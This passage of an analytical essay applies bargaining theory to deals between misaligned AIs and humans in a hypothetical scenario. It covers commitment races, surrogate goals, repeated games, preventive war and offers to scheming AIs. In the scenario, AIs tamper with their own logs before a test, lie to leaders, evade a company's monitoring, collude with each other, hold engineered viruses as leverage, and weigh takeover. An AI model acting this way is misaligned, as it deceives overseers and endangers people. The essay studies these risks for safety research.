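The period before T can turn into a race. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. The first to do this wins, and if both do it at the same moment, they crash.

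Kokotajlo argues that an AI that chooses only by the future consequences of its actions will give in to a believable threat, because once the threat has been made, giving in is the better option. It will also make threats whenever it expects others to give in. Each AI therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has committed to, even though it would decide better if it learned more first. For example, two AIs might each resolve early on to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, with one defining fairness by Nash's solution and the other by Kalai and Smorodinsky's. When they meet years later, they could end up at war because their definitions differ.

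Kokotajlo argues that even a capable AI might commit to a ruinous threat, because the pressure is to commit early, possibly before the AI is wise enough to see the danger. People seldom carry out such threats, but an AI might be different. It can bind itself by changing its own code, which people can't do, and it may expect so few future dealings with others that its reputation hardly matters. In 2019, Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races would be a big problem.

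An AI can also respond to a greedy demand by accepting it only some of the time. Suppose the rebels demand 70%, and Elara-3's side, which thinks 50% is fair, accepts with a probability slightly below 5/7. The rebels can then expect slightly less than 50% on average, so they gain nothing by asking for more than half. This is a good defense against an opponent that works out the consequences before it commits, but it is much less effective against one that has already committed or sincerely believes 70% is fair. Talks with those opponents fail about 29% of the time.

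*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an AI make its own commitment before modeling its opponent. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and made only the weaker claim that a small overlap between demands need not lead to disaster.

A reader's comment on *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes how that could work. Suppose both sides have committed to taking 51%. Instead of going to war, each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, so they lose six points in total because their demands overlapped by two. If they demanded 70% and 50%, the same rule would leave them with 30% and 10% and destroy the other 60%. The rule keeps losses from small mistakes small, provided that each side can destroy exactly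 as much as it means to.

Agent-4, Deep-2 and Elara-3 are in a better position than AIs that meet as strangers, because they talk directly before any of them commits to a demand, and each can change its demand after hearing the others'. A race to commit first is more likely when each side can see what the other has done only after a delay. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60%, and each discovers only afterward that the other has done the same.

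### Making failure less harmful

Sides that can't be sure of agreeing can still try to make disagreement less harmful. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for changes to the rules of a negotiation that leave every side at least as well off, however the negotiators would have behaved. Economists call a change that hurts nobody and helps somebody a Pareto improvement. These rule changes are "safe" because nobody has to estimate how likely the talks were to fail.

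In the main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand it. An unarmed country loses badly to an armed one, so by default both bring armies. If both then demand the desert, they go to war. Under the improved arrangement, both countries forbid their representatives to bring armies and tell them to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as a war.

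| Who demands the desert | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the representatives go by without armies | What the countries really get without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives see the same numbers with and without armies, so they should make the same demands as before, and neither country gains or loses bargaining power. The only difference is that when both make a demand, the countries get 1 each instead of −3. For example, if each representative makes the demand a quarter of the time, one in 16 cases would have led to war under the old arrangement. The new arrangement raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

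This works only if the representatives play two games the same way if the payoffs are the same, and never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does. They must also be unable to make further commitments of their own. Each country's instructions must be binding and visible, and must apply only if the other country gives matching ones. Otherwise, one country could send an army against an unarmed opponent. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, examine versions that rely on promises the sides can verify only afterward, and find that even working out whether a safe improvement exists can be computationally hard.

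A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* suggests giving an AI an extra, otherwise meaningless goal, so that others will threaten that goal instead of the things that matter. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business. Bob could make his AI care just as much about Alice burning $100. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost to herself and with the same chance of getting her way. If Bob's AI refuses and Alice carries out her threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

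In the 50/25/25 scenario, Elara-3's surrogate goal might be to stop the rebels from wrecking expensive equipment of their own. If the rebels believed Elara-3 had this goal, they could threaten to wreck the equipment and expect the same concessions as they would for threatening a plague. Elara-3's side would get no larger share of space, but nobody would die any longer if the talks broke down.

The rebels have to believe that Elara-3 cares equally about both threats, and they need a reason to switch targets. According to *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, a threatener may have private information that makes the original target look better. Elara-3 could respond by making its surrogate goal a slightly easier target, but that would weaken its bargaining position.

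Protection from the worst outcome could also make a side greedier. If Elara-3 knows that failed talks will do no real damage, it may demand more, and the rebels may then refuse to take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore considers a condition under which each side demands what it would have demanded if the other had refused the arrangement. An AI that sets its demands before adopting its surrogate goal may also demand more, because it already knows that the threats will be harmless. If it adopts the goal first, it will choose its demands as if the threats against that goal were real.

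The sides might also disagree about which safe improvement to use. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution in which programs read each other's code and renegotiate when their first demands clash. In the paper's example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for principals who prefer different times, and a third time is worth 1 to both principals. If both assistants insist on their principal's favorite, there is no meeting and both principals get nothing. They can fall back on the third time if both are willing to renegotiate.

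DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player expects to do at least as well with a program that is willing to renegotiate this far as with one that isn't. The main assumption is that no player expects harsher treatment for being willing to renegotiate. If all players use such programs, each is guaranteed at least the worst payoff it could get from any efficient outcome.

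For two sides dividing space, that guarantee is modest, because the worst efficient split for either side gives it nothing. But it matters when war is worse than surrender, as it would be for people who might die in the war. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which one AI demands 50% and another demands 80% and threatens to use a doomsday device. They could agree that if the talks fail, both will try to take over without using the device. They would still fight, but the device wouldn't destroy what they were fighting over.

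Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give language models a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and measured whether a model gave in to both equally often. Explaining the idea in the prompt worked poorly. Further training worked much better, and so did a three-step method in which the model detects a money-burning threat, rewrites it as an ordinary one, and answers the rewritten version without seeing the original.

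The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In a separate set of scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' behavior by at most 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models. GPT-3.5 was an exception on the main test, because it often refused to rewrite the threats. The models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are several generations old, and current models would probably follow the three steps more reliably. The experiment covered only the side that receives the threat and can give in or refuse, so no threatener had to be convinced that the surrogate goal was real.

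## Does each side gain by keeping its word?

After the sides agree on a split, each must repeatedly decide whether to stick to it. An AI might stick to it because it values keeping promises, or because breaking the deal would leave it worse off.

### Promise-keeping as a value

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think an AI won't value its word for its own sake. They make the case in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People who deal with the same neighbors again and again benefit from a reputation for honesty. Evolution couldn't easily produce an instinct that applies only when reputation is at stake, so it produced a general distaste for cheating, which is why people sometimes keep promises that no longer benefit them. AI training works differently and is unlikely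 to produce the same distaste. A capable AI would still keep its promises when it calculated that doing so was useful.

Even if training gave an AI something like honor, its promises might not last. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a young AI to a four-year-old, and most adults wouldn't feel bound by promises they made at that age.

Their argument is about deals in which an AI promises humans a share of the universe if humans let it grow into a superintelligence. But they think two superintelligences could hold each other to a bargain, because each could examine how the other makes decisions. If they are right, Agent-4 won't leave Elara-3 its quarter of space out of honor, but it might do so because Elara-3 can examine how Agent-4 makes decisions.

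In *Honorable AI*, the LessWrong contributor Kaarel argues that an AI could be honorable without sharing human tastes. Suppose an AI never lies and can commit itself, meaning that it can turn itself into an AI that will do a certain thing and can tell whether it has succeeded. Humans offer it half the universe if it will destroy all other attempts to build advanced AI for 1,000 years and otherwise leave people alone. The AI can't say yes falsely, and saying no gets it nothing, so if it prefers the deal to nothing, it commits itself, truthfully says yes, and keeps its promise. Some people have both traits, and neither depends on sharing human tastes. Kaarel therefore thinks a random human-level mind is much more likely to be honorable than to want the future humans want.

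Kaarel also admits that most people probably wouldn't keep such a promise to aliens, and that the commitment might have to survive a million years of learning and growth. He adds that it is unclear how to make an honorable AI or recognize one. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* suggests that AIs with alien motives might reliably turn down chances to seize power, just as image classifiers can be reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes no human would. But it also says that depending on this is extremely dangerous.

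So an AI with alien goals could be honorable, but nothing in the 50/25/25 scenario suggests that Agent-4 is. Its training rewarded honesty only where training could check it. Agent-4 later tampered with its own logs before a government test and told dozens of national leaders that it served all of humanity. Elara-3 is a better candidate. The AI Futures Project suggests that honesty can carry over from one model to the next, because the developers of an honest model notice when its goals drift and can correct them. But this honesty is toward its developers, and if a later president ordered Elara-3 to take back the other three quarters of space, its training would favor obeying.

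### Repeated games

An AI that doesn't value keeping its word may still keep it if breaking it would leave it worse off. Suppose two AIs choose in each round whether to keep an agreement. If both keep it, each gets 3 points. If both break it, each gets 1. If only one breaks it, that AI gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round of this game, known as a Prisoner's Dilemma, each AI does better by breaking the agreement whatever the other does, so each gets 1 point when both could have had 3.

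If the same two AIs meet in every round, each can retaliate when the other breaks the agreement. Suppose each AI keeps the agreement until the other breaks it, and then breaks it in every later round. Let T be the payoff for breaking the agreement while the other AI keeps it, R the payoff when both keep it, and P the payoff when both break it. The discount factor, δ, is how much a point in the next round is worth compared with a point now. It is below 1 if the AI is impatient or if there might not be a next round.

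Keeping the agreement forever is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

Breaking it brings T now and P in every later round, which is worth

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

An AI does at least as well by keeping its word if the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ turns this condition into R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the discount factor has to be at least 2/4, or 0.5, for keeping the agreement to be worth as much as breaking it. At 0.9, keeping it is worth 30 points and breaking it is worth 14. At 0.2, keeping it is worth 3.75 points and breaking it is worth 5.25.

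AIs that plan over millions of years should have discount factors close to 1, so they should be very good at this kind of cooperation. It could work well for small breaches of the 50/25/25 deal. If inspectors found that one side was hiding a few thousand chips, the others could switch some of theirs back on until it complied. They wouldn't have to retaliate forever. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Tit for Tat, a simple strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, does well against a wide range of opponents.

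But the threat of retaliation deters betrayal only while the victim can still hit back. Two players who know they will play exactly ten rounds have no reason to cooperate in the tenth. A tournament can solve this by making the number of rounds random, but in real life it is sometimes obvious that one side has become strong enough to betray the other safely. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of European powers that broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist.

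An AI that seizes all of space has also reached the last round. Suppose a betrayal succeeds with probability q and brings 5 points in every round from then on, while a failed attempt brings 0 points in every round. With a discount factor of δ, betrayal is worth 5q/(1 − δ) and keeping the agreement is worth 3/(1 − δ). Both are divided by 1 − δ, so an AI gains by betrayal if its chance of success is above 60%, however patient it is.

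### When one defection can end the game

The same comparison applies to a fight over a resource. A side keeps the deal as long as its share is at least its chance of winning times the fraction of the resource that would survive the fight. This assumes that each side values the resource in proportion to how much it gets and that the loser gets nothing. For example, if a fight would destroy 20% of the resource, a side with a 25% share keeps the deal unless its chance of winning is above 25/80, or about 31%.

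The table shows how high a side's chance of winning has to be before it gains by defecting.

| Share under the deal | If a fight destroys nothing | If it destroys 20% | If it destroys half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Above 25% | Above 31% | Above 50% |
| 50% | Above 50% | Above 63% | Never |
| 75% | Above 75% | Above 94% | Never |

By this rule, Agent-4 and Deep-2 are far from the point where they would gain by defecting. Elara-3's side would defect at once if it cared only about space, but it stays in the deal because of the harm the other two AIs could do on Earth.

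The treaty's surveillance is meant to stop Agent-4 from adding to its stock of engineered viruses. If the United States also destroyed the viruses Agent-4 already has, people would be safer, but Elara-3's side would lose much of its reason to keep the deal. A side can also become more likely to win by growing faster than the others.

Whether a side gains by keeping the deal depends on its chance of winning with a surprise attack, which may be better than its chance in an open fight. Suppose two equally strong AIs have 50 units each, a fight would destroy 20 of the 100 units, and whoever strikes first wins 70% of the time. Each AI can expect 56 units from striking first, which is more than the 50 it has. Changing the split doesn't help, because satisfying both would take at least 112 units. Fearon describes the same problem between states. With these losses, an equal split is safe only if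 the first to strike wins no more than 62.5% of the time. Anything that gives early warning of an attack therefore makes the deal easier to keep.

### Mutual dependence

A side may also keep its word because it needs the other side. Agent-4 and Deep-2 cooperate for this reason before the final deal. In October, the Chinese government's hackers steal Agent-4's weights, and DeepCent lets Deep-1, the model that later becomes Deep-2, study them with little supervision. Deep-1 starts a few copies of Agent-4, gets around DeepCent's monitoring and talks to them. Deep-1 has computing power and the company's trust, and Agent-4 knows how to make Deep-1 much more intelligent. Hundreds of thousands of copies of the two AIs then work together throughout DeepCent's research, an arrangement the AI Futures Project compares to a corporate merger.

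In an organization like this, a defector would have to plan its betrayal among copies of the other AI. It would also gain very little, because neither AI can seize power alone. The defector's chance of winning after a betrayal is close to zero, so even a small share of the joint winnings is better.

Dependence can protect a deal even when one side could win a fight. Suppose A has 40 of 100 units and would win 60% of the time. If a fight destroys 20 units, A can expect 48 from defecting (60% of the remaining 80), so it defects. But if 30 of those 80 units depend on work that only B can do, only 50 would survive B's defeat. Defecting would then be worth 30 to A, so A would keep the deal.

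But an AI can learn to do its partner's work. By late October, DeepCent's tests show that its own model is nearly as capable as Agent-4. DeepCent is also worried about sabotage, so it freezes all its running copies of Agent-4, ending the merged organization after only a few weeks. The two AIs remain partners because neither can beat the United States alone and Agent-4 soon has foreign governments and weapons to contribute.

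Elara-3 doesn't depend on either of them. It could become superintelligent and easily defeat both, which is why the AI Futures Project has the three AIs build an enforcer. The AIs could try to make themselves depend on each other, for example by letting one side make all the chips and another supply all the power. That might work for a few years on Earth, but once each AI had its own factories in space, it could replace whatever the others had supplied.

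### Rival offers

When three parties have a deal, one may break it because someone has offered it a better one. Two of them have even more reason to turn on the third if they can impose a new split without a fight. Any split of 100 units can then be undercut, because at least one party has a share that the other two can take and divide between themselves.

The table shows what could happen to the 50/25/25 deal if any two of the three AIs had this power.

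| Who agrees to the split | Deep-2 | Agent-4 | Elara-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Agent-4 and Elara-3 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Deep-2 and Agent-4 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Deep-2 and Elara-3 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Both members of each new pair get more than they had under the previous split, and the party they leave out can always make one of them another offer. An equal three-way split is no safer, because any two parties could go from 33 units each to 50 by leaving out the third.

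The parties may stop switching if they think a step ahead. Suppose Agent-4 and Elara-3 have 50 units each, and Deep-2 offers Agent-4 60. If Agent-4 accepts, Deep-2 will have only 40, so Elara-3 can win Deep-2 over by offering it 50, leaving Agent-4 with nothing. Agent-4 therefore has a good reason to refuse. This reasoning can hold a pair together, but it doesn't determine which pair will form, and the third party still gets nothing.

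In the scenario, the three AIs are not equally strong. Agent-4 and Deep-2 probably couldn't impose a split on Elara-3, so Elara-3 should be able to play them off against each other. Their joint takeover attempt has a 10% chance of success, so if Agent-4 got a third of the winnings, the attempt would be worth only about 3.3% of space to it. The joint deal promises Agent-4 25%, but Elara-3 could offer it 30% to turn against Deep-2 and, if they won, keep the remaining 70% for its own side.

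Nobody in the scenario tries this. One good reason is that Deep-2 controls much of China's military technology, and an AI that has lost its share of space has little reason to hold back its weapons. Cutting out Agent-4 would also be dangerous, because of its viruses. The three-way deal is more stable than the table suggests, but only because a party that was cut out could do so much harm.

### Would AIs side with each other against humans?

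Humans could also be the third party, bargaining with two or more misaligned AIs. The humans would then want to win over one of the AIs before the AIs made a deal with each other.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the *AI 2027* scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve. He reasoned that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors and air filters to protect people from engineered viruses. Kokotajlo replied in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) that this helps only if the second-strongest AI is friendly and not too far behind. In the discussion that followed, Lukas Finnveden of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, wrote that if all the superintelligences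 were misaligned, they would probably work together to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils.

A commenter called GideonF wasn't convinced. If three AIs took over and split the universe equally, each would get a third, so humans could offer one of them 80% to defeat the other two. But here too, the other two could make a rival offer of 85%, since keeping 7.5% each would be better than losing everything.

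The alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis replied that humans can't really take part in this bidding. They can't enforce a deal with a superintelligence or tell whether its promise is genuine, so it would betray them once they were no longer useful. They could ask the AI for tools to check its promises, but it would design those tools to exploit bugs in the humans' proof-checking software or gaps in their understanding.

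Ruthenis also argues more generally that AIs can negotiate with each other much faster than with humans. Humans would be in the position of a pre-industrial tribe that tries to play two colonizing nations off against each other. The tribe meets each nation's envoys occasionally, but the envoys meet each other all the time and share a history that the tribe knows nothing about. They soon realize that the tribe is scheming with both of them. One nation uses the tribe's offer as a bargaining chip, the other makes a better offer, and the two settle at the tribe's expense, even though they hate each other more than they hate the tribe.

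Colonial history doesn't fit this story very well. Colonial powers often fought each other, and native peoples took sides. Some peoples, such as the Cherokee, did much better than others, such as the Pequot, and their choice of allies seems to have mattered. Even so, the United States later drove most of the Cherokee off land that its treaties had guaranteed them. Yudkowsky and Soares mention the East India Company, which backed the commander Mir Jafar's bid to rule Bengal and soon effectively ruled it instead. A weaker party may gain for a while from competition between stronger ones, but it needs that competition to last.

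Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, asked in the same discussion why AIs would collude with each other when they could side with some group of humans. A single AI that changed sides could report all the others. Humans can back their offers with legal institutions that they want to preserve anyway. AIs plotting a takeover plan to lie and break the law, so they have less reason to trust each other. Davidson compares them to revolutionaries who turn on one another after winning. Humans also might not have to offer much if the AI has diminishing returns to resources, and only a few people would have to agree to the deal.

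Finnveden answered that the AIs wouldn't have to rely on promises if they could arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover. Finnveden also thought it less than 50% likely that humans would credibly offer AIs a large share of all future resources, even if doing so could prevent a takeover. Once AIs were capable enough, people probably couldn't judge which AIs were misaligned or which technical proposals would leave humans in charge.

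Davidson granted that superintelligent AIs would eventually be competent enough to make useful deals, while humans might not be. But some evidence of a plot might be easy to understand, such as an AI's attempt to copy its weights out of a datacenter. Much of the disagreement depends on how capable the AIs are. Humans have a reasonable chance of outbidding AIs they can still monitor and pay, but probably not superintelligences, so humans would need to make their offers early.

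### Human offers to AIs

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes offers to misaligned AIs that have no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. An AI like this can expect more capable models to replace it. It could accept an offer from humans now, or it could help a later misaligned AI take over and hope for a reward. But the later AI doesn't exist yet, so it can't agree to anything in advance, and it may well have different goals.

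The AI might admit that it is misaligned, report security holes or stop sabotaging safety research. In return, the company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until humans had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. This would give the AI a stake in humans staying in control.

An AI that values resources linearly would trade a 1% chance of controlling everything for a guaranteed share of just over 1%. If it thought there was only a 50% chance that humans would keep their word, they would have to offer it just over 2%. No company can promise anyone 2% of the universe. The proposal is more practical for an AI with modest wants, such as one that cares about its own well-being or about animal welfare.

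Nardo, in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, describes a similar scheme that the law professor Gabriel Weil suggested. AIs would promise to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and humans would compensate them later if they had complied. In the comments, one reader objects that an AI could manipulate society more easily if prominent people believed they owed it something.

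Yudkowsky and Soares make a more basic objection in *Can't we make the AI promise to be friendly?*. Humans can't tell an AI that will keep its promise from one that won't, so they will treat both the same, which gives the AI no incentive to keep its word. Paying only after checking that the AI kept its promise solves this if humans can still examine and control the AI when the payment is due. It doesn't help if the AI has become a superintelligence by then, because it can take what it wants without waiting to be paid.

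AIs have reasons to distrust humans, too. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* explains that humans have so much control over what an AI sees and believes that it may not be able to tell a real offer from a test. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) suggests that a company mark its most important statements with special tags and promise never to lie inside them, with a few stated exceptions. The company would filter the tags out of users' messages and report publicly on whether it had followed the policy. It would also promise not to make fake offers of cooperation to models that don't know about the policy. This last promise could limit research, because researchers learn a lot about AIs by putting them in made-up situations.

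At least one test has used real money. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes how Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let the model Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it didn't want to do. In some cases they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and they donated the $4,000. But offering money had no more effect than offering to let Claude take its objections directly to Fish, who works on model welfare. The experiment shows that an offer can change an AI's behavior, but not that payment makes the difference.

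Transformer also notes that a deal with one copy of a model may not bind the other copies. And if a company pays for evidence of past scheming, an AI might scheme, keep the evidence and sell it later.

In the 50/25/25 scenario, OpenBrain would have had to make its offer before Agent-4 appears in September 2027. Redwood Research guesses that a misaligned AI's prospects improve drastically once it can fully automate AI research, and Agent-4 is already a superhuman AI researcher. OpenBrain would have done better to offer a deal to Agent-4's predecessor, Agent-3. Tests in November suggest that Agent-3 may also be misaligned, so OpenBrain might have been able to get evidence from it, in exchange for a share of resources, about itself and about Agent-4, which it was helping to build. By November, Agent-4 is considering a deal with humans on its own initiative, but it is also gathering allies and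 weapons. In December, it demands a quarter of space in return for a deal.

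## What happens when one side grows stronger?

A deal that suits both sides now may stop suiting one of them if their relative strength changes. If one side grows faster, it will eventually be strong enough to demand better terms, and the other side will have to accept them. The side that is falling behind can see this coming, so it may start a preventive war, fighting while it still has a reasonable chance of winning.

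Fearon points out that a declining side can have reason to fight even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later. In 1914, German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and destabilize Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody would have believed it would keep that promise once it was stronger. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the First World War by itself, but it made German leaders more willing to risk war.

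### When the declining side fights

Suppose a resource yields 1 unit a year forever, and a unit next year is worth d units now. A war settles ownership for good, but permanently destroys a fraction k of the yield. The declining side would win a war this year with probability p, but from next year on its chance would be only q.

If it fights now, it can expect

p(1 − k)/(1 − d).

If it waits, the most it can get this year is the entire yield, which is 1. After that, the rising side makes the offers, and it will offer just enough to prevent a war, which is q(1 − k) a year. Waiting is therefore worth at most

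1 + dq(1 − k)/(1 − d).

The declining side fights if the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − d and rearranging gives the condition for war:

(1 − k)(p − dq) > 1 − d.

For example, suppose d is 0.95 and the declining side's chance of winning falls from 40% to 10%. If war destroys 20% of the yield, the left side is 0.8 × 0.305 = 0.244, which is greater than the right side, 0.05, so there is war. If war destroys 90%, the left side is only 0.031, so there is peace.

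In the first case, fighting is worth 6.4 units to the declining side and waiting is worth at most 2.52. Yet both sides would prefer a permanent 35/65 split to war. The declining side would get 7 units instead of 6.4, and the rising side would get 13 instead of 9.6. But a year later the rising side could cut the other's share from 35% to 8%, because by then the declining side could expect only 8% from fighting.

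The calculation assumes that both sides know all these numbers, care only about their average share, and can't borrow against future years. It also assumes that power shifts only once and that the loser of a war gets nothing.

The result depends heavily on who makes the offers after the shift, because a declining side that can credibly refuse bad terms later has much less reason to fight now. Fearon, like the formula above, has the rising side make the offers. Powell has the declining side make them, so it can demand everything above what the rising side would get from a war. In the example, the declining side then gets 28% a year instead of 8%. This makes waiting worth 6.32 units, only slightly less than the 6.4 from fighting. If war destroyed 21% of the yield instead of 20%, there would be peace.

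### Faster growth leaves less time to pay

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* gives three reasons to expect large shifts in power between AIs and humans. AIs get better as developers use more data and computing power. Some abilities appear suddenly as AIs are scaled up. And AIs that help to build better AIs could improve at an accelerating rate. Goldstein limits the argument to AIs with roughly human-level power, because bargaining theory is of little use when one party is so strong that it would lose almost nothing by fighting.

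The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. If the fall from 40% to 10% took a week instead of a year, the rising side could offer only a week's yield before the shift. With the same yearly discounting, d for one week is about 0.999, so the declining side would fight even if war destroyed 99% of the resource. Patience has a similar effect, because one year's yield means little to an AI that plans over millions of years. The patience that helps AIs cooperate in repeated games can therefore make a preventive war more likely.

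A slow shift is much less dangerous. If the same fall took seven years in equal steps, the rising side could prevent war by giving the declining side 97% of the yield in the first year, gradually reducing this to 77% in the seventh, and giving it 8% from then on. So an AI that improves steadily can be much easier to keep peace with than one that improves in jumps, even if both end up equally capable.

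Only relative growth matters between two AIs. If both double their abilities every month, perhaps neither gains an advantage. But AIs with unequal computing power are unlikely to grow at the same rate, and the advantage can increase over time, because the AI with more chips can run more copies of itself to do AI research.

In the 50/25/25 scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 are the declining side. They put their chance of a takeover at 10% and expect it to fall to zero as the United States improves Elara-3. With p = 0.1, q = 0 and d = 0.95, they should fight if war would destroy less than half of what they want. They want space, and a war on Earth would destroy little of it, so under the formula they should attack even though they would probably fail.

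Elara-3 also can't hand over a full year's yield before the shift, as the formula allows the rising side to do, because none of the parties will collect any territory in space for decades. If the rising side can't hand over anything until after the shift, the declining side gains by fighting over any fall in its chances, however small. A promise of 75% of space is worth little to Agent-4 and Deep-2 if Elara-3 can become superintelligent first and then discard the deal.

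In a later survey, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell doubts that many real shifts in power between states are large enough to cause this, since a state that is falling behind can spend more on weapons. Agent-4 and Deep-2 have less room to respond this way because they have far fewer chips. Powell also notes that with three parties, power can shift a great deal when one of them changes sides. If Deep-2 joined Elara-3, Agent-4's prospects would suddenly collapse without any advance in technology.

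### Concessions that shift power

Sometimes the deal itself makes one side stronger. In Fearon's example, Finland refused in 1939 to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted to defend Leningrad. The islands mattered little in themselves, but the Finns feared that Stalin would use them to press for more, and the refusal led to war.

Computing power is a similar case for AIs, because a side that gives up chips also loses some of its ability to defend the chips it keeps. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* gives two more examples, an AI's right to improve itself and an off-switch that humans control. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, since even a limited right to it shifts some power.

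That seems too pessimistic. In later work that Powell discusses, Fearon shows that two states can bargain over strategic territory without fighting if each small concession changes the odds of winning only slightly. War becomes possible when a small concession changes the odds suddenly, as the loss of a mountain pass might. Powell calculates how large that change has to be when the side making the concessions also makes the offers. If both sides are very patient, it is k/(1 − k), where k is the share of the resource that war destroys. If war destroys 20%, the change has to be 25 percentage points. AIs could therefore trade small amounts of computing power or small improvements, but a single upgrade that might produce a superintelligence could change the odds suddenly enough to make war possible.

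### The advantage of striking first

A first-strike advantage can also break a deal between equals. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back.

Powell treats this as another shift in power. A side that chooses to talk gives up its chance to strike first and hands that chance to the other side. Suppose A wins with probability p + f if it attacks and p − f if B attacks. To keep the peace, A needs a share of at least (p + f)(1 − k), and B needs at least (1 − p + f)(1 − k). These add up to more than the whole resource if

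2f(1 − k) > k.

In the earlier example of two equally strong AIs, each wins 70% of the time when it strikes first, so f is 0.2. No split was safe when war destroyed 20% of the resource. If war destroys 30%, an equal split holds, because the left side is then 0.28 and the right side is 0.3.

Fearon thinks first-strike advantages usually make bargaining between states harder without ruling out every deal. The European powers of 1914 had lived in peace for some time with the same weapons. This is less reassuring for AIs, because their weapons may change every few months.

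One AI may also be harder to destroy than the other. Elara-3 depends on large datacenters, and an Iranian drone swarm has already hit one of them. Agent-4 has copies in more than a dozen countries and on hidden servers, so Elara-3 would struggle to destroy it in a single attack. An AI that is hard to destroy has less reason to strike first out of fear, and its rival gains less from a surprise attack.

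### When the stronger side no longer needs the weaker one

Mohseni's paper examines whether people and AIs will keep benefiting from each other as AIs improve. In its model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. The AI is fully productive only if humans get enough to keep supplying labor, institutions and infrastructure. Otherwise, it produces a fraction θ of its full output. θ ranges from 0, where the AI depends completely on humans, to 1, where it doesn't depend on them at all.

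An AI that doesn't care about humans will give them at most 1 − θ of the resources, because that is all their cooperation is worth to it. If humans could also destroy a fraction γ of its output, they could get up to 1 − θ + γ. Suppose humans need 10% of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. If θ is 0.7, a deal could give them that much, since they could get up to 30% even if γ is zero. If θ is 0.95 and γ is 0.02, they could get at most 7%, which is less than they need.

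This limit doesn't depend on how capable the AI is, because a more capable AI gains more from human help but can also do more without it, and the two effects cancel out. Humans become worse off when they lose their leverage, which Mohseni assumes will happen as AIs improve. If the AI also wants unlimited resources, it would have to be nearly perfectly aligned to keep humans as well off as before.

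The paper also has a version of the preventive-war problem in which humans can stop AI development instead of going to war. They stop it when the later deal would leave them worse off than the present one, even if a different later deal would be better for both sides. If the AI could commit to a later deal in advance, humans would stop development only when no later deal would be better for both sides.

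Much of this also applies to deals between AIs, although such a deal can hold even if it leaves a party worse off than if the others had never existed. Elara-3 needs nothing from Agent-4 and Deep-2, so θ is close to 1 from the start, and their only leverage is the harm they can do. Mohseni measures that harm against the stronger side's output, but Elara-3's side also cares about people, and a plague that killed a billion of them would be just as terrible after Elara-3 had built more factories. Agent-4 and Deep-2 may therefore keep their leverage until Elara-3 can protect people from their viruses, which could be well after it has outgrown them economically.

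### Does a deal bind the next AI?

Unlike a state, which outlives the leaders who sign its treaties, an AI that makes a deal may be obsolete within months. The 50/25/25 deal would have to outlast Agent-4, Deep-2 and Elara-3 by decades, so their successors would have to honor an agreement they did not make.

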